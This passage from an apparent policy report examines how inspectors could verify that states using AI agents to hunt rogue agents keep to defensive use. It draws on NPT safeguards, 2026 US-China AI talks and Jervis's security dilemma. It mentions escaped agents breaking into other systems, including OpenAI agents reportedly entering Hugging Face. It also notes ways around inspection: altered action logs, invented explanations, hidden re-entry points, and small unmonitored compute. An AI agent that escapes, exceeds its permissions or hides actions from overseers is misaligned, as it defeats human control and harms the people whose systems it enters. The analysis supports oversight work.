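Hostility between enforcers gives some protection against this, because rivals often want to embarrass each other. In 2014, for example, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It would therefore make sense to pair enforcers with rivals instead of allies. This helps most with violations that threaten the rival, and much less with an attack on a small country that neither enforcer cares about.

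The usual reply is that peers can share their results, and there are precedents. Argentina and Brazil, which both ran secretive nuclear programmes in the 1980s, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so others don't have to rely on the two neighbours' findings. Under Open Skies, every member could obtain the photographs from any flight. New START allowed less sharing, although Washington regularly published both countries' weapons totals.

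The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering where Wagman used to chair a risk group, goes further. Its members assess one another's laws and publish the reports. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public list, and banks then treat them with more caution. The 2016 report on the United States gave the country the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Yet the task force has never put the United States or China on its list. Peers can evidently publish an unflattering report about a great power, but the penalties have fallen on weaker countries.

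Published results would still be valuable to non-holders if enforcers couldn't edit them. The rules could require inspectors to send their findings to every member at the same time, before the inspectors' own governments could bargain over them. Enforcers would object that the findings might reveal weaknesses in their defences. They could reasonably delay the technical details for that reason, but delaying the verdict would give them time to make a deal.

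### Inspectors from middle powers

Another way to prevent collusion is to bring in inspectors from countries that have no such agents. *AI needs trust* (September 2026), published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia prepare for this role. A country with leading AI laboratories might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to steal a rival's methods. Australia has no leading laboratory to favour and no advanced programme that would benefit from stolen secrets.

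The Lowy Institute commentary draws on Australia's experience with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 the talks stalled because one state could block the text, so Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and has an office for nuclear and chemical verification. It also has a small AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years, but neither body is responsible for verifying AI agreements. The commentary recommends that the government fund joint research by the two and test monitoring equipment in some of Australia's 160 data centres. Early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing.

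That technique suits the kind of agreement the commentary has in mind, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. It would not help much with an enforcer that was allowed to train and run agents, because inspectors can't tell from electricity use whom an agent is attacking.

Neutrality is also a problem. A country without laboratories still has interests, and the commentary acknowledges that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because it is a US ally. An Australian inspector who found an American violation would be reporting on the country that Australia relies on for its defence. A mixed team might work better, with members from an American ally, a country close to China and a state that depends on neither, all seeing the same evidence. No single government could then suppress a finding, though each might be pressured to silence its inspector.

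Middle-power inspectors would also need help to understand systems that their own countries can't build. They could learn from the enforcers, though they would then depend on them, or hire people who used to work for the leading companies. They might start with simpler tasks, such as testing isolation and storing logs where no enforcer could alter them, and leave judgements about an agent's purpose to the other enforcers. The test-ban treaty is an encouraging example of dividing the work this way. It is not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so nobody can use it to demand an on-site inspection. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and every signatory can receive their data.

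### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China would be the most likely enforcers. In September 2026 they opened a new round of talks with an AI dialogue that *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as their first. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had already announced plans for an incident line.

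Just afterwards, the two governments each published a text saying they would hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House version calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

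Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough for the alert channel or what each would have to tell the other. Bessent later said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also planned to exchange advice on testing advanced models.

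Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The two leaders remained far apart on international rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

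The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

The two governments' published commitments don't include inspections, data exchanges or any other verification. The promise about military operations would be hard to verify anyway, because a human who approves whatever an AI system recommends is still "involved", and nobody has defined a "major" operation. The incident channel is more practical. If an American agent escaped and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident, but Beijing would have to rely on Washington's account.

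Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two governments began inspecting each other's missiles in 1988.

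## Did the nuclear exemption breed distrust, and did the distrust matter?

Non-holders asking for inspection of AI enforcers could warn that nobody will trust a regime that exempts its strongest members. The NPT offers evidence on this, because it has exempted the weapon states from compulsory safeguards since it came into force in 1970. Non-weapon states have complained about the exemption throughout, but complaining is easy, and a regime can survive a lot of it. Resentful members do more damage if they refuse new obligations, and the most if they leave.

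It is also hard to tell why a government is resentful. A diplomat who condemns double standards may be objecting to unequal inspection, the slow pace of disarmament or an attack by a weapon state, and often to all three. Sending more inspectors to the weapon states would reduce resentment only to the extent that unequal inspection caused it.

### What went wrong at the review conferences

According to Hibbs, some of the treaty's members have used its review conferences, held about every five years, to ask for fairer safeguards since the 1980s. They got furthest in 2010, when the members adopted by consensus a plan whose Action 30 called for wider safeguards on peaceful facilities in the weapon states. Action 30 committed the weapon states to very little. Any extra inspections would come under the existing voluntary-offer agreements and depend on what the IAEA could afford. Comprehensive safeguards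 and Additional Protocols would apply to everyone only "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved", so the weapon states would keep their exemption for as long as they had weapons.

Little followed. A few governors raised the subject at the IAEA board's deadlocked budget meeting in June 2013, and one cited Action 30 in asking the weapon states to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants. The IAEA's 2024 list still had only ten facilities.

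In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Tannenwald describes unequal safeguards as one of four main grievances. The other three are that nuclear deterrence protects only some countries, that no institution monitors disarmament as the IAEA monitors non-proliferation, and that the weapon states want to discourage other countries from enriching their own uranium. She thinks the central problem is disarmament. Non-weapon states thought they had joined a treaty that would lead to a disarmed world, and they now see it as a way of managing the world as it is.

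The history of failed conferences mostly supports her claim. The 1990 conference broke down over disarmament, a stalled test ban and the lack of assurances for states without nuclear weapons, according to IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. In 2005 the United States and other nuclear-weapon states would not acknowledge thirteen disarmament steps they had accepted five years earlier.

The dispute that came closest to being about inspection took place in 1995, when the members had to decide whether to make the treaty permanent. Egypt, Syria and several other Arab states at first would not agree unless Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. They settled for a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join. But Israel is not one of the five weapon states, and Tannenwald notes that asking it to accept safeguards was a diplomatic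 way of asking it to give up its weapons.

The same issue was still causing disputes twenty years later. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the final document in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The German think tank DGAP adds that a growing number of non-weapon states were also frustrated with the pace of disarmament.

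In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement, because the draft mentioned its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Every other member was apparently willing to accept the draft's language on safeguards. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) quotes the draft's passage on Additional Protocols, which encouraged states to conclude one but called this a sovereign decision.

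The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he knew it lacked consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites was no longer in the draft.

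Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern in which a single regional issue deadlocked all three conferences. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the quarrel over Iran hid the draft's own shortcomings. The weapon states, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), they removed calls to begin disarmament negotiations and milder requests for transparency. The final draft still included a plan for members to discuss the weapon states' national reports in person at the next conference, in 2031. This would have let other states ask questions but given them no new inspection rights.

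A conference can succeed even after an attack on an inspected site. Israel destroyed an inspected Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the members still reached consensus in 1985. Chatham House credits the United States and the Soviet Union, which put their differences aside to protect the treaty. In 2026 the weapon states were divided over Iran, Ukraine and North Korea. No conference seems to have failed because of the weapon states' exemption from safeguards.

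### Refusing new obligations

Tannenwald also makes the stronger claim that resentment has made non-weapon states unwilling to do more for the treaty. They have resisted tougher safeguards, tighter rules on withdrawal and international arrangements for supplying nuclear fuel. She thinks they objected because they saw these proposals as unfair rather than ineffective, though she grants that security and economic interests may also play a part.

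The clearest example is Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol and opposes making the protocol a standard for everyone. At a preparatory meeting for a review conference, a Brazilian delegate said members should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the obligations of the two classes of state.

Brazil's refusal to accept a protocol is partly an objection to unequal inspection, since a protocol would give inspectors much more access in Brazil than the Chinese or Russian protocols give them in China or Russia. But Brazil's 2008 defence strategy also ruled out any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament.

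Brazil also has more practical reasons for refusing the protocol. It argues that its joint inspection agency with Argentina is a substitute. It enriches uranium in centrifuges whose design it wants to keep secret, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA about how much of them inspectors could see. Its nuclear submarine gives it another secret to protect. A government with these interests might have refused the protocol even if the weapon states had accepted full inspection, and it would have found unfairness a more respectable reason to give in public.

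South Africa shares Brazil's grievance but responded differently. Both belong to the New Agenda Coalition, six countries that press the weapon states to disarm and that complained after the 2026 conference about those states' lack of flexibility. Yet South Africa has had an Additional Protocol since 2002 and wants every country to have one, while accepting that it is voluntary. Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also have protocols, which leaves Brazil and Egypt as the only coalition members without one. More than 140 states worldwide have one in force, so most governments that resent the weapon states have evidently accepted more inspection anyway.

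Pakistan's refusal to negotiate probably did more damage. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against trading with states outside the treaty. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. It then blocked talks in Geneva on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, citing the "discriminatory waiver" for India. The dispute over unequal treatment thus helped block an agreement that, in Hibbs's view, would have made inspecting the weapon states clearly worthwhile.

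Pakistan also had a strategic motive. Its delegate argued that nuclear trade would help India widen its lead in material for weapons, and a ban on producing such material might have made that lead permanent. Still, Pakistan was reacting to a special favour to a rival, not to the general privilege of the five weapon states.

AUKUS has raised a similar suspicion of favouritism. Under this 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are to help Australia, a non-weapon state, acquire nuclear-powered submarines fuelled with weapons-grade uranium. The fuel would come under the same exception as Brazil's. China says the plan is proliferation and breaches the treaty. Australia replies that the fuel will arrive in sealed reactors, that it will not enrich or reprocess uranium, and that it will agree special arrangements with the IAEA.

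The dispute is poor evidence that unequal inspection makes states uncooperative. The loudest critic is China, a nuclear-weapon state whose own submarines are not inspected. Indonesia, a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, responded in 2022 by asking for closer oversight of naval fuel rather than refusing inspection. An AI regime could face a similar dispute if an enforcer lent an ally an agent on special terms, because other non-holders would want to know why they could not have one.

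### Iran

Iran has gone furthest in refusing inspection while staying in the treaty. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

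That September, Iran agreed in Cairo to let inspections resume. Britain, France and Germany then brought back UN sanctions, and Iran stopped implementing the deal, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*. In November the board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium and open the bombed sites to inspectors, as JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reported. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, when inspectors had still not regained access to key facilities, according to Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). It was the first such referral in twenty years.

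The two sides start their accounts at different points. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, starts with questions that Iran had failed to answer for more than six years before June 2025, and does not mention the bombing. It stresses that the board repeatedly delayed the referral to give Iran time to change course, and that Iran let inspectors into no nuclear facilities in the latest reporting period.

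At the 2026 review conference, Iran's delegates emphasised that two nuclear-armed states had bombed the inspected facilities of a non-weapon state, in violation of international law. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful, and it rejected its referral to the Security Council as political and unlawful, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The dates support part of each account. The unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations were years older than the attacks, so the attacks cannot explain why Iran did not answer them. The attacks do help explain why Iran shut inspectors out of plants they had been visiting until June 2025. The number of American power stations the IAEA inspects seems to have mattered little in either case. Iran's complaint is about a weapon state that used force, and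 full safeguards on American civilian reactors would not have addressed it.

Force would be a bigger problem in an AI regime, because the enforcers' job would be to disable other people's agents. A non-holder that had admitted inspectors and then suffered an attack might respond as Iran did. Inspecting the enforcer could help in a way that nuclear safeguards cannot, by establishing whether it had used its agents within the rules.

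The Iran case also tests whether inequality stops states from enforcing a treaty. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, argued in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that inequality and slow disarmament destroy solidarity among the members during a crisis over compliance, when they need it most. The 2026 referral gives his argument only limited support. The board approved it by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Argentina, Chile and Peru were among the co-sponsors. The board had taken fifteen months to act, and some of the abstainers may have felt the resentment Müller describes. But two of the three votes against came from China and Russia, which are weapon states and benefit from the inequality. The third came from Niger.

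### Who left

Only North Korea has left the treaty. The other members have never settled whether its withdrawal in 2003 was valid, so some people count 190 members and others 191. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

North Korea's dispute was over inspections of its own sites. In 1993 the IAEA suspected that it had made more plutonium than it admitted and asked to see two waste sites. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision. It left ten years later, after the United States had accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. It blamed American hostility and the IAEA, which it considered a tool of the United States. Inspecting more American reactors would hardly have kept it in the treaty.

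India's absence from the treaty fits the argument about unfairness better. Its leaders have long called the treaty discriminatory. As in Brazil's case, their condition is disarmament, and they say they would sign if the weapon states committed to a timetable for eliminating their arsenals. Tannenwald describes sceptics who think India would have wanted nuclear weapons whatever the existing weapon states did. She replies that countries with no interest in such weapons voice the same grievances, so these cannot all be excuses. Her reply is a fair defence of the complaints, but it does not show that they caused any country to build a bomb.

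The treaty's near-universal membership counts against the view that unfairness is fatal to a regime. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition*, used the nuclear regime to examine the claim that only a fair regime can be highly robust, which a single clear counterexample would refute. They judged fairness by the regime's own bargain, so they did not have to decide what justice between countries requires. The regime was unfair by that standard because its members had turned the non-weapon states' promises into detailed rules and left the promise of disarmament vague.

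Hasenclever and colleagues judged the regime's robustness by how members behaved after shocks. In the early 1990s the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in three more countries, Iraq's secret programme came to light, and North Korea first threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other members kept their commitments and in 1995 made the treaty permanent. Hasenclever and colleagues describe their analysis as a sketch rather than a proper case study, and they accept that injustice strains the regime and could threaten it in the long run.

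Even a government that resents the NPT has good reasons to stay in it, because leaving would alarm its neighbours and it might lose access to nuclear trade. In 2017, 122 governments expressed their frustration by adopting a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, but none of them left the NPT. There is now some discussion of withdrawal in Germany, but it is about protection rather than resentment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that Germany could in certain circumstances withdraw lawfully, and could give up that option in return for credible security guarantees.

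### Whether governments act on unfairness

A few researchers have tried to examine motives more directly than votes and membership figures allow. Müller and two colleagues, Marco Fey and Aviv Melamud, studied West Germany from the 1960s to the 1980s in *The Role of Justice in Compliance Behavior*. West Germany is a useful case because unequal inspection was one of its main complaints in the 1960s. The study concludes that a member that considers a regime unjust may respond with "contested compliance" and come into conflict with it.

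West Germany's behaviour in 1975 seems to fit. It ratified the treaty in May, and in June it agreed to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, over American objections. The sale was legal, since safeguards would cover the plants. But German reactor builders also needed orders, so it is hard to say how much resentment contributed to the decision.

A single case can show that a sense of injustice may affect what a government does, but not how often this happens. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes documents in which West German officials disagreed about what conditions to set for joining and whether to join at all. They also got part of what they wanted. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom kept its own inspectors and the IAEA used their work. This made inspection more tolerable for West Germany without changing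 France's status.

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, asks more broadly whether disarmament by the weapon states would increase support for non-proliferation. Knopf compares the arguments for and against each way it might do so, covering security, bargaining within the regime, norms, domestic politics and psychology. On security, for example, a government worried about a regional rival may not care how many warheads the United States has, but the rival may itself be a weapon state, as China is for India. Since neither side's arguments hold everywhere, Knopf infers that some link probably exists and that its strength varies from case to case.

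In his own summary, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf says unfairness is the most powerful reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. Research shows that people can react strongly when they think someone has broken a bargain with them. Similarly, a non-weapon state might refuse to help enforce the NPT even though it doesn't want more countries to have the bomb. Knopf expects disarmament to have only a modest effect overall. He thinks other countries judge the weapon states less by the size of their arsenals than by signs that they intend to give them up, such as ratifying the test-ban treaty.

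This careful reasoning shows what could happen but leaves open how much of it does. President Obama's commitment to disarmament in 2009 provided a rough test. Tannenwald credits it with a much better preparatory meeting the following month, and the 2010 conference reached consensus. Christopher Ford, an American official turned commentator, argues in New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”* that the better atmosphere did not lead governments to change even their stated positions, let alone their behaviour. Knopf could answer that non-weapon states had reason to doubt that the United States meant to disarm, since it never ratified the test-ban treaty and planned to modernise its arsenal.

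### How much of it was about inspection

Knopf and Ford disagree about disarmament, which most people in the field regard as the larger grievance. If disarmament has only a modest effect on cooperation, wider safeguards in the weapon states would presumably have a smaller one.

Hibbs reached much the same judgement in 2013. He thought developing countries and most non-weapon states were "far more focused" on the weapon states' duty to disarm than on unequal safeguards. Opening more plants in the weapon states to inspection might slightly ease the sense of unfairness, but it would probably not persuade critical states to support the test ban or a ban on producing material for weapons. He still saw a case for safeguards at some important installations, for security and transparency.

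Hibbs offered no survey of governments to support this, but he had followed the subject for years and had more reason than most to think it important. Later events support him. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed over other issues. Brazil and India both named disarmament as their condition. In their 2025 paper, the Non-Aligned countries did ask for full-scope safeguards in the weapon states, but partly as a way to measure disarmament.

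There are two reasons not to take his judgement too far. First, governments tend to stop pressing demands they have no hope of winning, and non-weapon states may talk less about equal safeguards because they have been asking since 1967. Second, their complaint about disarmament includes a demand for inspection. Tannenwald notes that they regularly propose formal ways to monitor disarmament, which the weapon states firmly reject. Most of these governments probably care little about who inspects the fuel at American power stations, but they would like someone to verify the number of warheads.

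On this evidence, unequal inspection of civilian plants accounts for only a small part of the distrust. It has drawn complaints since the 1960s, strained West Germany's early relations with the treaty and given Brazil one more argument against the Additional Protocol, but it does not seem to have led any state to leave the treaty. Slow disarmament has done much more harm, as has the use of force in Iran's case.

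The proportions could be different for AI. Non-weapon states resented an unfulfilled promise of disarmament, whereas AI enforcers might never promise to give up their agents. Non-holders could then hold them to little more than a promise to use those agents only for defence. If inspectors ignored that promise and checked only the enforcers' ordinary AI services, they would repeat the nuclear practice of counting fuel at power stations, and would probably earn about as little goodwill from non-holders.

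## Can an inspector tell defensive use from offensive use?

If non-holders had only a promise of defensive use, they would need inspectors who could recognise a breach. Diplomats faced a similar problem between the world wars, when they tried to ban offensive weapons while letting countries keep defensive ones. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) drew on their arguments to explain how countries that only want to be safe can end up threatening one another.

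### Forts and navies

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else, but states have fewer harmless options. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

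According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell a defensive force from an offensive one. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning when a neighbour prepares to attack, and agree to ban the weapons an attacker would need. Otherwise, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and can't be told apart from them. The dilemma is worst when attacking is also easier, because striking first is then the best way for a state to protect what it has. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this.

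Interwar diplomats disagreed about whether anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister thought the only way to tell was to examine a country's intentions. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could recognise the clear cases on either side even without a precise dividing line.

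Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. He thinks the essence of defence is keeping the other side out of your territory, so a purely defensive weapon, such as a fort, can do this without being able to enter theirs. Weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive. Many others can be defensive or offensive, depending on the situation. Anti-aircraft weapons, for example, have to wait for enemy planes to arrive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

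An AI agent that only guarded its owner's networks would be defensive, much like a fort. An enforcer's agents would also have to operate in other countries, because a rogue agent could be running in any of them. The enforcer would want them to arrive without warning, so that the rogue agent had no time to copy itself elsewhere. By Jervis's tests, they would be offensive weapons even if the enforcer were entirely honest. He also observes that peaceful states with extensive commitments often have to behave like aggressors, and few commitments could be more extensive than stopping rogue agents everywhere.

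To learn an enforcer's purpose, inspectors would therefore have to look at what it did with its agents, since they would learn little from the agents themselves.

### What nuclear inspectors never had to decide

IAEA inspectors count material and do not judge what a state wants it for. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines diversion, for a state with a comprehensive agreement, as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make explosive devices "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds plutonium missing does not have to discover the motive. When the agency's analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain bomb material, they do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them.

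Nuclear inspectors look for a "significant quantity" of material, which is roughly enough that nobody can rule out a bomb. Examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Norman and Baute (2021) note in *Detecting Nuclear Material Diversion At The State-level* that the standard agreement treats accounting for material as a measure of fundamental importance. Inspectors state their technical conclusion in terms of "material unaccounted for".

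The agency does check for some misuse of equipment. An operator could secretly make plutonium in an inspected reactor by putting in undeclared uranium and taking it out later. But inspectors can look for this by tracking physical objects, as they do for missing fuel.

Arms control supplies no method either. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) criticises writers on AI for often conflating the IAEA's checks on civil programmes with arms control between rival states. Inspecting an enforcer's use of its agents would be closer to arms control. But nuclear arms control has mostly restricted the number, type and testing of weapons rather than their use. When Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, neither side could verify the other's compliance, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes.

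An AI treaty could still borrow the idea of "purposes unknown". Enforcers would have to account for everything their agents did, and any action they could not explain would count as a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove a hostile motive. But an enforcer could make up an explanation. If a state replaces diverted nuclear fuel with dummy fuel, inspectors can measure the dummy, but they could not measure an explanation in the same way.

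### Four definitions of defensive use

Suppose a rogue agent is running on a rented server in a non-holder's territory, and the server also holds patient records for a local hospital. An enforcer's agent breaks in through a software flaw, copies the whole disk as evidence and deletes the rogue agent. It then leaves a hidden way back in, in case the rogue agent returns. Whether this operation was defensive depends on which definition the treaty uses.

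If a use is defensive whenever its *target* is a prohibited agent, the operation counts as defensive. But the enforcer has deleted the target, and the best remaining evidence that it existed is a copy the enforcer holds. The definition could also justify entering almost any computer. Jervis describes how the Austrian statesman Metternich argued that great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states, because trouble inside one state could disturb its neighbours. An enforcer could similarly claim a duty to supervise other people's servers because trouble on one could affect others.

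A treaty could instead base the test on the trigger, allowing an enforcer's agent to act only against a rogue agent that had already attacked somebody. This would prevent many abuses, but it would also stop enforcers from acting before a rogue agent did any harm, which is much of the reason for having them. If the treaty also allowed action against an "imminent" attack, inspectors would have to judge the enforcer's forecast. They could at least check whether the enforcer recorded the threat before breaking in or only afterwards.

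*Authorisation* is the easiest of the four to check. An operation counts as defensive if the host country or an international council approved it first, and an inspector can look for a dated approval. But a council can approve an attack, and an enforcer can obtain approval with false evidence. Approval also takes time, and a rogue agent might copy itself to other servers while officials review the request. A cooperative host could switch the server off itself, so enforcers would mostly need to break in where the host was slow or unwilling, and those hosts would be the most likely to call the break-in an attack.

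A definition based on *effect* counts the operation as defensive only if it disables the rogue agent and does little else. Deleting the agent would qualify, but copying the hospital's records or leaving a hidden entrance would not, even if the enforcer had good reasons. The host's own engineers can examine the server for these effects, so a non-holder would not have to rely entirely on the enforcer's records. The engineers might find the hidden entrance, but they could easily miss the copying, because copying a file need not change it. This definition also counts an accident, such as crashing the hospital's system, as offensive.

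A workable rule would probably combine authorisation with limits on effect. An outside body would approve a named target, the agent could disable it but not take unrelated data or remain there, and the host could examine the server afterwards. President Woodrow Wilson had a similar idea before the United States entered the First World War, when he wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight. The rule would forbid some useful operations and allow some harmful ones, but inspectors could apply it without having to judge anyone's intent.

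### The weaknesses in cryptography

Such a rule works only if the enforcer's agent enters somebody's computer. It would not cover an enforcer that uses its agents to discover something and then exploits the discovery at home.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

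Defenders can use the same knowledge to choose which systems to replace as attackers would use to choose which to break. The companies say the research is defensive because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans, and support the government's call for others to hurry too.

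All of this fits a defensive purpose, but it would also fit a government that warned the public while using the weaknesses to read foreign messages. Nothing in the statement suggests that the United States is doing this. But a foreign government could not rule it out, because an agency that decrypts messages it has already intercepted leaves no trace on anyone else's computer.

An inspector can't rely on secrecy to identify offensive use either, because a careful defender and an attacker would both keep quiet, at least for a while. Jervis compares weapons that depend on surprise to concealed knives, which suit attackers better than defenders. But if the companies published their methods now, criminals could use them before defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems.

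Outsiders have had trouble judging even how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

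One outsider, Britain's cybersecurity agency, did get further. After a briefing from the US government, it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). An ally can evidently check such a claim if the holder shares enough information. But the confirmation didn't cover what anyone was doing with the weaknesses, which a non-holder would also want to know.

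### What inspectors could observe

Inspectors cannot observe intent, so they would have to look for evidence that bears on it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that countries start by agreeing what to share for inspection, including a trained model's numerical weights, code, training data and logs, with protections so that nobody has to hand over everything. Four kinds of evidence seem most useful for inspecting an enforcer's agents.

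| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | That the enforcer is using the agent it declared and not an altered version | The same agent attacking on different instructions; copies on undeclared computers |
| The agent's permissions | Which networks, tools and passwords it can use | Abuse within those permissions; wider permissions that last an hour; an agent that breaks out of its limits |
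| Action logs | What the agent did, when and to which systems | The reason for an action; anything the enforcer left out or altered; later use of what the agent learned |
| Approved targets | Whether somebody approved an operation before it began | False grounds for approval; what the agent did once it was inside |

Researchers have worked mainly on identifying what ran, using attestation and other evidence-gathering tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that much of verification is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code somebody used and can then test them. It adds that deciding whether a technical rule achieves its political purpose takes a separate analysis. An inspector could confirm that an enforcer ran the declared model with the declared code and still not know whether non-holders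 should be worried.

Their proposals also cover only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. That scope suits the training of a frontier model, but a single break-in might need only a few chips for an afternoon. An enforcer could therefore follow the rules at its large data centres and run the offensive operation somewhere else.

The evidence is more useful when inspectors combine it. If the logs show an agent inside a server that is not on the list of approved targets, inspectors have found a breach, whatever the enforcer's motive. If the host country's records show a visit that is missing from the enforcer's logs, inspectors have found a more serious breach.

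An agent's permissions can also show that it has more capability than its job requires. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. Inspectors could similarly ask why an agent that hunts rogue software has tools for damaging power stations. Jervis warns that such inferences can be wrong, partly because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. The enforcer might answer that a rogue agent could take over a power station and that its own agent has to practise for that.

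### How many records to read

An inspector who can't read every record can read a random sample, much as New START's inspectors picked missiles at random. The IAEA (1982) set out a formula for this in a technical manual on nuclear inspections:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

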